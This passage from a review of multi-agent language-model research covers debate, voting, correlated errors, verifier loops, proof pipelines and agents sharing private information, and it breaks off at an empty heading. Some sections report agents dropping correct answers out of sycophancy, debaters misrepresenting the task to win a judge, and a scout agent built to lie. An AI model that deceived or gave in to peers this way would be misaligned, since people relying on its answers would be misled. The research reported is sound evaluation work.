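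VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports that 75% of the five-agent debates that Outshift staged ended in unanimous agreement on the wrong outcome. Outshift, a part of Cisco that sells tools for coordinating agents, sponsored the article. The article doesn't give the models, the questions or the share of agents that were wrong at the start. Very hard questions could produce 75% even if debate did no harm, so the figure is not evidence about debate in general.

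Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger ones may make better use of each other's arguments. The earlier comparisons with stronger models were mixed. Debate led with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of Tran and Kiela's benchmarks, but a better prompt for the single agent removed most of that lead. Debate lost slightly with GPT-4.1 in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Strong models may also disagree less. The GPT-5 agents in DyLAN usually agreed at once.

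### Why agents give up right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared votes before and after debate for ten teams of three agents. The teams combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed from strongest to weakest. Each test had 100 questions and five repetitions. The table gives the vote's accuracy before and after two rounds of debate for five of the teams.

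| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The largest losses were in teams with weaker models. The accuracy of a team of three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point on every benchmark.

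When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The fewer other agents shared a right answer, the more likely an agent was to abandon it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, which is plausible. But a right answer that no other agent gives is also more likely to belong to a hard question, on which the agent might have changed its answer without reading any messages.

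In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents. They looked at questions on which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. On CommonsenseQA, 82% of these debates failed to end in agreement on the right answer when there were two Qwen agents, and 43% failed when there were three. These rates include debates in which the agents never agreed, so they overstate how often an agent gave in.

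GPT-5-mini then rated each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100. The ratings had a 0.90 correlation with how often agents abandoned correct answers. Part of this correlation is built in, because the rater's instructions define sycophancy partly as changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning, so both measures depend on how often an agent changes its answer.

Telling agents to resist agreement helps only a little. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were "relatively 'agreeable'", and found that prompts favouring an agent's own solution led to longer debates and better answers. Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony to a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees. In debates between two Qwen agents, or between Qwen and Llama, accuracy on CommonsenseQA varied by two to three points depending on the instructions.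 None of the combinations reached the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone.

Wynn and colleagues tried a different instruction, which offered agents a payoff for correct answers but gave them no new way to tell which argument was sound. It did not significantly reduce the number of times agents changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases the number rose.

Some of Yao and colleagues' debates improved on a single agent. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen agents scored 72.1% after debating, compared with 66.5% for a single answer. Yao and colleagues didn't compare the debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, so voting may account for much of the gain.

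### Different models often make the same mistakes

If copies of one model tend to fail together, a natural remedy is to use different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's HELM and 349 on Hugging Face's.

When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

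These matches matter because a right answer from a minority of models can win a vote only if the other models split their votes among different wrong answers.

Models from the same company matched more often, by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the probabilities models give to each option. Part of the pattern may come from the tests, because as models improve, more of their remaining errors will be on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

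In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes the vote's low score to correlated errors, but the vote could score below the best model even if errors were independent, because it gives the 14 weaker models equal weight.

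Combining models with less correlated errors does not necessarily make their vote more accurate. In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B on 250 questions. The correlation in whether the voters answered correctly fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points. To improve the vote, the added model has to be right on questions the original model gets wrong, and often enough to change the majority.

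### Debate between different models

In an early test of debate between different models, Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard 20 school maths problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone and Bard solved 11, while together they solved 17 through debate, though a gain of three problems could easily be luck. In larger tests by Wynn and colleagues, debate improved the MMLU score of the team with one of each model from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

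The best evidence for mixed-model debate comes from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Their agents looked for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4, such as a maths problem that didn't follow its instructions or a claim that the evidence didn't support. The models had something to learn from each other, since a judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair.

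Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate. In a competitive debate, two agents try to persuade a judge of opposite verdicts. In a consensus debate, the agents revise their answers towards agreement. In their own collaborative version, each agent tries to supply evidence that the other has missed, and a judge decides. The table shows F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, and gives more weight to finding errors. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge in debates that have one.

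| Pair | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did badly with every pair. The debaters misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the judge learns nothing from the debate, because an agent that aims only to win has as much reason to argue for a false verdict as for a true one. They also note that other researchers have found settings in which competitive debate does inform a judge.

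Consensus debate helped slightly when the two models were about equally good, but it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by four points when its partner was the much weaker Mistral Small. Collaborative debate lowered the score less with this pair, and with the other three pairs it scored higher than the stronger model alone.

The gain does not seem to come only from using more tokens. At about 14,700 tokens per question, collaborative debate also beat a vote among 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama alone. A vote that used both models levelled off at an F2 score of about 82. Collaborative debate between the same models averaged 83.5 over ten runs and scored 86.3 in an earlier single run, so its lead over the mixed vote may be about 1.5 to 4 points.

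It is less clear how much of this lead comes from the agents reading each other's work. In the collaborative version, debaters must quote their evidence, and a program checks that each quotation matches the source exactly. They also list possible flaws in their own claims and state how confident they are. The program skips the debate when the initial verdicts agree. A fairer test would let a single agent use the quotation check and list possible flaws in its own claims.

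The advantage was also smaller on other tasks. Collaborative debate with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.6% on school maths, while Qwen scored 90.8% using the same number of calls. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, debate scored 20.0% against 13.3%, a difference of two problems.

### Comparing arguments instead of counting answers

A majority vote ignores the reasoning behind each answer, so it fails when the only agent with the right answer is outnumbered. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that looks for the point where the agents' reasoning diverges.

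The program splits each agent's solution into short steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree in which solutions share a trunk while they agree and branch where they differ. At each fork, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. If three agents misread a discount as 20% of the original price and a fourth correctly applies it to the reduced price, the auditor has to judge only that step.

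An ordinary language model might favour the branch with more supporters. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches from problems with known answers. The majority was right in only some of the pairs, so the auditor couldn't learn to rely on the number of supporters.

They added the auditor to four existing multi-agent systems built on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.2 points higher than with a majority vote. For debate, average accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.9%. A general-purpose judge that read the solutions scored 55.9%, slightly worse than the vote, so adding a judge did not by itself improve accuracy.

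The auditor's advantage was clearest when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. It chose the right answer in 65% of these cases on school maths and 82% on problems from the AMC mathematics competition. The overall gains are much smaller because such cases are a minority, and an auditor can overrule a majority that was right. The auditor also benefited from training that the voting agents didn't have. Giving a single agent the same training would help show how much of the gain depends on comparing several solutions.

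Voting can be far more useful on the individual steps of a long task than on its final answer. In Meyerson and colleagues' million-step Towers of Hanoi run, agents voted on each move. Suppose a model gets one move in a thousand wrong. It would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves, so a vote on complete solutions would have no correct ones to choose from. If five agents vote on every move and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million moves, which gives a 99% chance of completing a million moves without an error.

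The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every agent can see the full position, a program can easily compare the proposed moves, and no move requires much reasoning. The method also needs errors to be spread thinly across positions. If the model chose the wrong move more than half the time in even one position, adding more voters would make failure there more likely.

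## Experiments on reviewers, verifiers and repeated revision

A reviewer only has to find what is wrong with an existing answer, which should be easier and take less compute than a debate, in which every agent has to answer the question. The check can come from the model that wrote the answer, a second agent, or something outside the models, such as a test suite.

### Models that check their own work

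Two papers from 2023 made repeated revision popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, with no outside information. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had an agent that failed a task write a note about what went wrong, then try again with the note in its context. The failure signal came from outside the agent's reasoning, such as from a game environment or a test.

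Huang, Chen and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested how much revision depends on an outside signal. Revision helped on reasoning questions when the answer key limited it to wrong answers, because the right ones then stayed unchanged. Without the key, accuracy tended to fall, as it had in Du and colleagues' test on MMLU.

Many newer models recheck their work without a separate instruction. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length, but in only 1–2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An extra round of self-checking gained almost nothing with the two reasoning models and a little with the older ones. The phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but they are consistent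 with the idea that the extra round repeats work already done.

Developers also train models specifically to check and revise. For *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 414,890 examples of work on mathematical proofs. The task was to judge a proof in 57% of the examples, to revise one in 16%, and to write one from scratch in only 14%. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what such models can do in a revision loop, but it is still a reason not to expect much from one more request to "check your answer".

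### What review does to right answers

When the solver is strong, a reviewer has few errors to correct and many correct answers that it could make wrong. Fu and colleagues compared the first and final answers from one run of ChatEval on 371 school maths problems. In this workflow, three agents acting as a maths expert, a logic expert and a critical thinker discuss each problem for two rounds, and a fourth agent extracts the answer.

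| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 314 | 36 | 350 |
| Wrong | 6 | 15 | 21 |

The discussion lowered accuracy from the first expert's 94.3% to 86.3%. It corrected 29% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong. By the formula for a round of debate, a discussion with these rates raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below about 74%.

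At least one correct answer was lost without any expert being persuaded to change it. In a problem about counting fruit, every expert gave the correct answer, 12, but the final output was 10. A simple program could flag such failures by comparing the final output with the experts' last answers. Fu and colleagues examined only this lost answer in detail, so it is unclear how many of the other 35 were like it.

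Their experiments also included a simpler reviewer. In their version of AutoGen, a critic without tools comments on the main agent's answer for up to five rounds, without seeing the full record of that agent's tool calls. On hard competition maths, this pair scored 41.1%, compared with 67.7% for a single agent that used about the same number of tokens. On IFEval, which tests following detailed instructions, the pair scored 67.6% and the single agent 63.1%, again with similar token use. The results may differ because a critic can check a text against a list of instructions by reading it, but has to redo much of a long calculation to check it. The workflows also differed in other ways, so the critic may not explain the whole gap on either test.

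### When a verifier beats another attempt

Money spent on a verifier could instead buy more attempts at the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this choice. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability *f*. It then accepts any given attempt with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system makes *N* attempts and submits a random one of those accepted, its chance of success is

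$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right, and success cannot exceed it, however many attempts are allowed. The reviewer in the earlier calculation accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from a solver that is right 80% of the time, so the ceiling is 92.3%. Success is 72% with one attempt, 88% with two and 91% with three. A single attempt with the reviewer does worse than the solver's 80% alone, because the system has nothing to submit when the reviewer rejects a right answer.

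Iyengar found the same harm in real data. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. When the system submitted only patches that a language-model verifier rated at least 50% likely to be right, the figure fell to 25.1%. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts per bug, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

Repeating a check helps only if the verifier's mistakes vary. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote of nine judge calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a majority vote of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than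 a single call. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Those gains don't account for the budget used by the extra calls. When a judge call used as much of the budget as a new answer, making nine calls per answer scored 1.7 points below the best possible split of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. One call per answer was almost ideal on MATH-500 but scored 2.6 points below the best split on GPQA. A developer therefore has to measure the verifier on a sample of the actual task, as Iyengar's method does before dividing the budget.

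### Whether the verifier should be a different model

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The paper defines a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. The reviewer in the example has a gain of 12.3 points.

Verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model judged its own answers. A verifier accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers were more similar to its own. Training for reasoning made models worse at judging their own answers and better at judging those of other families. *VStress* (2026) also found that verifiers from different families helped the most.

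This supports using a different model as a reviewer, but the averages probably exaggerate the benefit. When a strong model judges other families' answers, they often come from weak solvers that make many errors it can catch, whereas its own answers leave less room for improvement. In some of the pairs with large gains, a user would get better results by having the verifier answer the question itself. The measure also assumes unlimited new attempts, although it did predict which pairs gained most when Lu and colleagues allowed ten.

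Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking it takes only a quick look at each row, column and box. Someone who doesn't know a fact generally can't check it either, unless they can look it up.

### Checking each step

A verifier that checks only the final answer may catch one agent's error too late, after it has misled the others. Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested earlier checks in *MAS-ProVe*, an ICML paper. In six multi-agent systems built on GPT-5-mini, they generated three candidates at each step and let a verifier choose which one to continue from. A step was either one agent's output or a full round of the system's work.

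The verifier was either GPT-5-mini as a judge, which explains its assessment in words, or one of two reward models, which produce only scores. The table shows the six systems' average percentage accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and a set of GAIA search tasks.

| Verifier | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 55.9 | 18.8 |
| Judge, after each agent | 74.1 | 58.8 | 22.5 |
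| Judge, after each round | 70.8 | 57.0 | 23.1 |
| General reward model, after each agent | 70.2 | 54.5 | 21.5 |
| Reward model for maths steps, after each agent | 67.5 | 51.7 | 18.6 |

The judge raised the average in every column, but its effect on individual systems was erratic. With a judge after each round, MAS-Zero gained 12 points on AIME 2024 and lost 8 on AIME 2025. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so luck on a few problems can produce swings this large.

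The systems with verifiers also generated three times as many candidates, and Venkataramani and colleagues didn't compare them with a vote among three runs without a verifier. A vote might have given much of the same benefit, because most of the improvement came from problems the systems already solved some of the time. With their best verifier settings, the systems solved more of these problems in all three runs, but they rarely became reliable on problems they had failed every time without a verifier.

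Two results could make step checks cheaper. The weaker GPT-4o-mini judged almost as well as GPT-5-mini, with an average within three points on each benchmark. Judges that saw only the latest step also did about as well as those that saw the full history. For MaAS, the system with the longest histories, showing only the latest step cut the tokens per question from about 8,800 to 3,000.

*MAS-Loop* (2026) trained a judge to choose between designs for multi-agent systems. The judge chose better when it could read a record of each design in operation than when it saw only the list of roles, tools and connections, but reading the record took about four times as many tokens.

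### Proof loops in mathematics

The most impressive results for repeated revision come from mathematical proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The same model plays every role, using different instructions:

1. The solver writes a proof, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
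2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. A verifier goes through the proof step by step and lists its faults. It labels each one either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a gap in the justification. It must not try to repair anything.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the list and removes false alarms.
5. The solver revises the proof, and the verifier checks it again.

The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. It gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

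The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had tested the same models by having each generate 32 proofs per problem and pick its best, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. This baseline also used a model to select among answers, so the loop's advantage must come from something else, such as revision, stricter checking or more computation.

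Huang and Yang give a reason to think computation matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and almost always ran out while writing the first draft. The second step gave it a new token allowance to continue. They also ran the whole procedure repeatedly to obtain a correct solution, so the comparison with 32 attempts doesn't equalise resources.

MathArena later ran the loop on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% alone. This is stronger evidence that the method works on new problems, though again the two runs didn't have equal budgets.

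Moshkov and colleagues entered a much larger revision loop in the 2026 IMO, using three versions of Nemotron and no external tools. In the first round, the system wrote 384 proofs for each problem, using eight different instructions. Two of the three versions then each judged every proof eight times. If no proof passed all 16 judgments, the system took up to 16 of the best proofs, attached the verifiers' criticisms and generated 192 revisions. It repeated this for at most eight rounds. A final panel scored each remaining candidate 48 times, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

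The official graders awarded 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. Four problems received full marks and the other two received one point each. In development tests, adding a second version of the model made it possible to solve problems that the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts added little. This is consistent with the argument for combining models whose errors differ, even though all three versions share an origin.

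Similar loops are now used on research problems. *Aletheia*, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it solved 6 of the 10 problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. It also autonomously tackled four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Without a run of the same model outside the loop for comparison, these results can't show how much the verifier contributed.

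Proofs suit this method for two reasons. First, finding a proof requires searching many possible routes, while a verifier can check one written route step by step. The solver can also use a good fault report to decide where to work next, which a vote doesn't allow. Second, the check is fairly reliable. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, though they did not measure how often. It raised false alarms more often, so they added the step that reviews its list. OSVerify, a proof-checking system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), similarly has one agent propose errors and another confirm them.

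Separate model verifiers can still make the same mistake. During the 2026 contest, Nemotron's own verifiers estimated a score of about 32 points, and a separate jury of models later gave nearly the same figure. Both gave too much credit to the proofs of the two unsolved problems. A formal proof checker avoids this kind of error because it accepts only valid deductions, though people or models still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

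### Tests in code

A failed test gives an agent information that it might not get from rereading the program. Such tests improved MetaGPT's results with 2023 models. A test is more useful when it passes fewer wrong programs, and Iyengar found that the number it passes depends on who wrote them.

Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a much more thorough set. The original tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the tests almost always missed a higher share of the stronger models' wrong programs. A likely explanation is that a weak model's mistakes break the program on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's mistakes appear only in unusual cases that a short test suite omits. Tests written for one generation of agents may therefore be inadequate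 for the next. GPT-4o also wrote fewer wrong programs, so its higher share doesn't mean that more bugs got through overall.

An agent can also use the environment to test an explanation for a failure. *DoVer* (Ma et al., 2026) forms a hypothesis about where a multi-agent run went wrong, intervenes at that point and checks whether the run now succeeds. This turned 18–28% of failed runs on tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses. Because the method was applied only to failed runs, it could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Rerunning a failed task without a diagnosis would also succeed some of the time.

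### The cost of more rounds

The first few rounds of revision usually bring most of the benefit. In the example with a reviewer, the second attempt adds 16 points, the third 3.5 and the fourth less than one. A study of plan revision covered in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that 96.5% of sequences settled within three rounds.

The 2026 IMO run levelled off early too. Its four fully correct proofs were ready within 76 minutes and the other two submissions within 100, though each day's contest lasted four and a half hours. The system had generated about 707 million tokens by the time it had all six submissions, and 2.31 billion by the end of the run. Moshkov and colleagues then let it continue past the deadline. After more than eight hours in total and another 610 million tokens, it found a better proof for one of the unsolved problems. Independent mathematicians gave this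 proof four points out of seven, whereas the official graders had given the submitted version one point.

Huang and Yang's loop takes at least seven calls even when the first draft needs no corrections: one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it. Most of these calls have to wait for an earlier one to finish, so the loop adds delay as well as tokens.

Extra rounds also give a weak verifier more chances to approve a wrong answer. If the verifier misses a certain fault 30% of the time and its errors are independent across checks, a proof with that fault has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five checks. A loop that stops at the first approval has this risk. Venkataramani and colleagues also name poor checking as a bottleneck in multi-agent systems that already include verifiers.

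### When to stop

A loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the agents or judges agree, or when the work passes an external test. The results below come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank these stopping rules.

| Stopping rule | System and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After two rounds, with no early stop | ChatEval, school maths | Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 86.3% |
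| When 16 model judgments all approve, or after eight rounds | Nemotron, IMO 2026 | 30 of 42 points; all submitted proofs found with 31% of the tokens |
| When a program passes the public tests | Repeated sampling, CodeContests programming problems | 15.2% solved, against 15.3% with no early stop; a quarter less spending |

A fixed number of rounds makes compute use predictable and guarantees that the discussion ends, but agents keep discussing answers that were already right. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy in debates fell further as the number of rounds grew.

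Agreement among debating agents is a weak reason to stop, because they influence one another and can settle on the same error. Separate judgments are safer. If each check independently misses a fault 30% of the time, requiring five passes in a row would let through only 0.24% of proofs with that fault. But this requirement also rejects more correct proofs. A verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of correct proofs would pass a correct one five times in a row only 59% of the time. With 16 judgments and a 5% rate of false alarms, a correct proof would pass every time in only 44% of cases. A unanimous verdict also offers little protection against faults that nearly every judge misses, and many faults on MATH-500 were of this kind.

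Stopping when a program passes its tests is the stopping rule with the best measured result. On CodeContests, Iyengar compared using the whole budget on every problem with stopping as soon as one program passed the public tests. Success rates were about the same, and stopping early saved 5% of the budget when it was small and 25% when it was large. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point on average. These tests rarely accepted wrong programs, and the system generated new programs instead of repairing failed ones, so the saving may not carry over to repair loops with weaker tests.

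The choice of which answer to submit matters as much as the stopping rule. The AutoGen pair returns the main agent's last answer, even if an earlier one was better. Nemotron's loop keeps every proof along with its scores, so a bad revision can't overwrite a good proof, and the system can still submit the best one if it reaches the round limit before the judges agree.

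## Experiments in which agents share information, code or a budget

In most of the debates and review loops above, one agent could have done the whole job, and the others added opinions. Agents depend on each other more when they hold different facts, edit the same program or spend from the same budget. Inconsistency is also easier to measure in these settings, because researchers can count conflicting code changes or facts that never reach the agent that needs them.

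### Splitting the input

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents. Each agent sees only its own share, and the agents exchange messages or files until they submit an answer. A run succeeds only if every agent's answer is correct.

The tasks differ in how much communication they need. To find the largest number in a list, one agent can collect a single number from each of the others. For running totals, each agent needs the total from the agent before it. To sort the whole list, an agent may need numbers from all the others.

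Liu, Yang and colleagues also gave a single agent the complete data. They define a team's relative coordination cost (RCC) as the share of the single agent's success that the team loses:

$$\mathrm{RCC} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SR}(N=k)}{\mathrm{SR}(N=1)}$$

Here SR is the success rate, *N* is the number of agents and *k* is the size of the team. On the hardest tasks, the single agent succeeded 80% of the time and a pair 41%, so the cost was 1 − 41/80, or about 49%. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell shows the single agent's success rate, the team's success rate and the resulting cost.

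| Agents | One agent can collect the results | Each agent needs its neighbour's result | Any agent may need data from all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 → 82.0 (15%) | 90.0 → 62.0 (31%) | 80.0 → 41.0 (49%) |
| 10 | 76.7 → 51.3 (33%) | 73.3 → 22.0 (70%) | 60.0 → 9.0 (85%) |
| 50 | 33.3 → 18.0 (46%) | 30.0 → 6.0 (80%) | 26.7 → 0.0 (100%) |
| 100 | 20.0 → 10.0 (50%) | 13.3 → 5.0 (62%) | 10.0 → 0.0 (100%) |

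The single agent does worse further down the table because larger teams come with more data. Each team member's share stays the same size, but the single agent has to read all the shares. On the hardest tasks, the gap between the single agent and the team shrinks from 51 percentage points with 10 agents to 10 points with 100, because the single agent then fails nearly every time too. As a proportion of the single agent's success rate, however, the gap rises from 85% to 100%.

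No team outperformed the single agent at any size or level of difficulty, even though this is the setting where a team has its best chance. The information argument assumes a perfect reader, and here the single agent is reading a very long input badly.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact percentages, because another table in the same paper gives pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents an average success rate of 34.4%, while the three figures given above for pairs have an average of 61.7%. With the lower figure, the average relative drop in success rate for a pair would be about 61% instead of 31%.

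The agents usually found a sensible pattern of communication. When they had to find a maximum, nearly all of them reported to one agent without being told to. They went wrong later, and 148 of 301 sampled runs failed, often for more than one reason. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered 208 after contacting 28 of 100 agents, but the correct total was 114. In 90 runs the agents ended with different answers, and in 86 they had all the data but miscalculated.

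The benchmark counts disagreement as failure only because it requires every agent to submit the right answer. A centralised system would need only the orchestrator's answer to be right, so the benchmark may overstate how much such a system would lose. However, Liu, Yang and colleagues found that on the hardest tasks, teams in which one agent collected the data did worse, because the volume of data overwhelmed that agent.

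### Facts that only one agent knows

In those tasks, the agents can tell that they need each other's data, whereas in a hidden profile they can reach a confident answer without it. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Together, the private points make the second candidate the better choice, but if the agents discuss only what they all know, they choose the first. Human groups often fail in the same way.

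Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports 400 such discussions about hiring, investment and buying property for each of several Claude models. In groups of four Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time. With the other models, a majority did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly 100% of the time.

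Four agents voting at random would produce at least three correct votes 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). Most of the models therefore gained little or nothing from the discussion, and some did worse than chance because the shared facts favored the wrong option. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem, though its groups still scored about 15 points lower than a single agent with all the information in its context.

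Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded what the agents told each other. Five agents chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right candidate. As in the earlier test on shared evidence, a placebo condition used messages about other questions.

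| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | – |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers from partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate did far better than a vote that used almost as many tokens, so exchanging messages helped. Voting is particularly unsuitable here because most agents initially favour the decoy.

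The placebo beat real debate because it disrupted this false agreement. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time after reading real messages and 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. Irrelevant messages spread the agents' answers across the four candidates, which returned accuracy to about chance. The placebo also used 48% more tokens. The same four names appear in every question, so even a misplaced message could look like an argument for one of them. Still, the result shows that real messages can do more to confirm an error than to correct it.

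The agents also omitted private criteria. All five disclosed both of theirs on only 6% of questions. If omissions were independent, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi would have expected 0.9%, which implies that agents mentioned a given private criterion roughly 60% of the time. A group can therefore discuss most of the evidence but rarely all of it. Putting the evidence into one context is much better if it fits, and in this test it took about a thirtieth of the tokens.

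Agents can't solve the problem just by trusting each other more. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could notice the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Telling agents to believe a lone dissenter would help in a hidden profile but do harm here.

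Talking to a partner can also take time away from finding facts. *The Cost of Coordination* tested ChatGPT-4o on situation puzzles, in which a player works out the story behind a strange scene by questioning a host. Pairs of agents were less accurate than single agents, although their questions were equally good. A statistical analysis links 47% of the loss in accuracy to discussion that replaced questions to the host. The number and quality of the questions don't explain the other 53%, which is consistent with trouble combining the clues. With twice as much time, both pairs and single agents asked more questions, but the pairs stayed as far behind in relative terms.

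### Editing the same program

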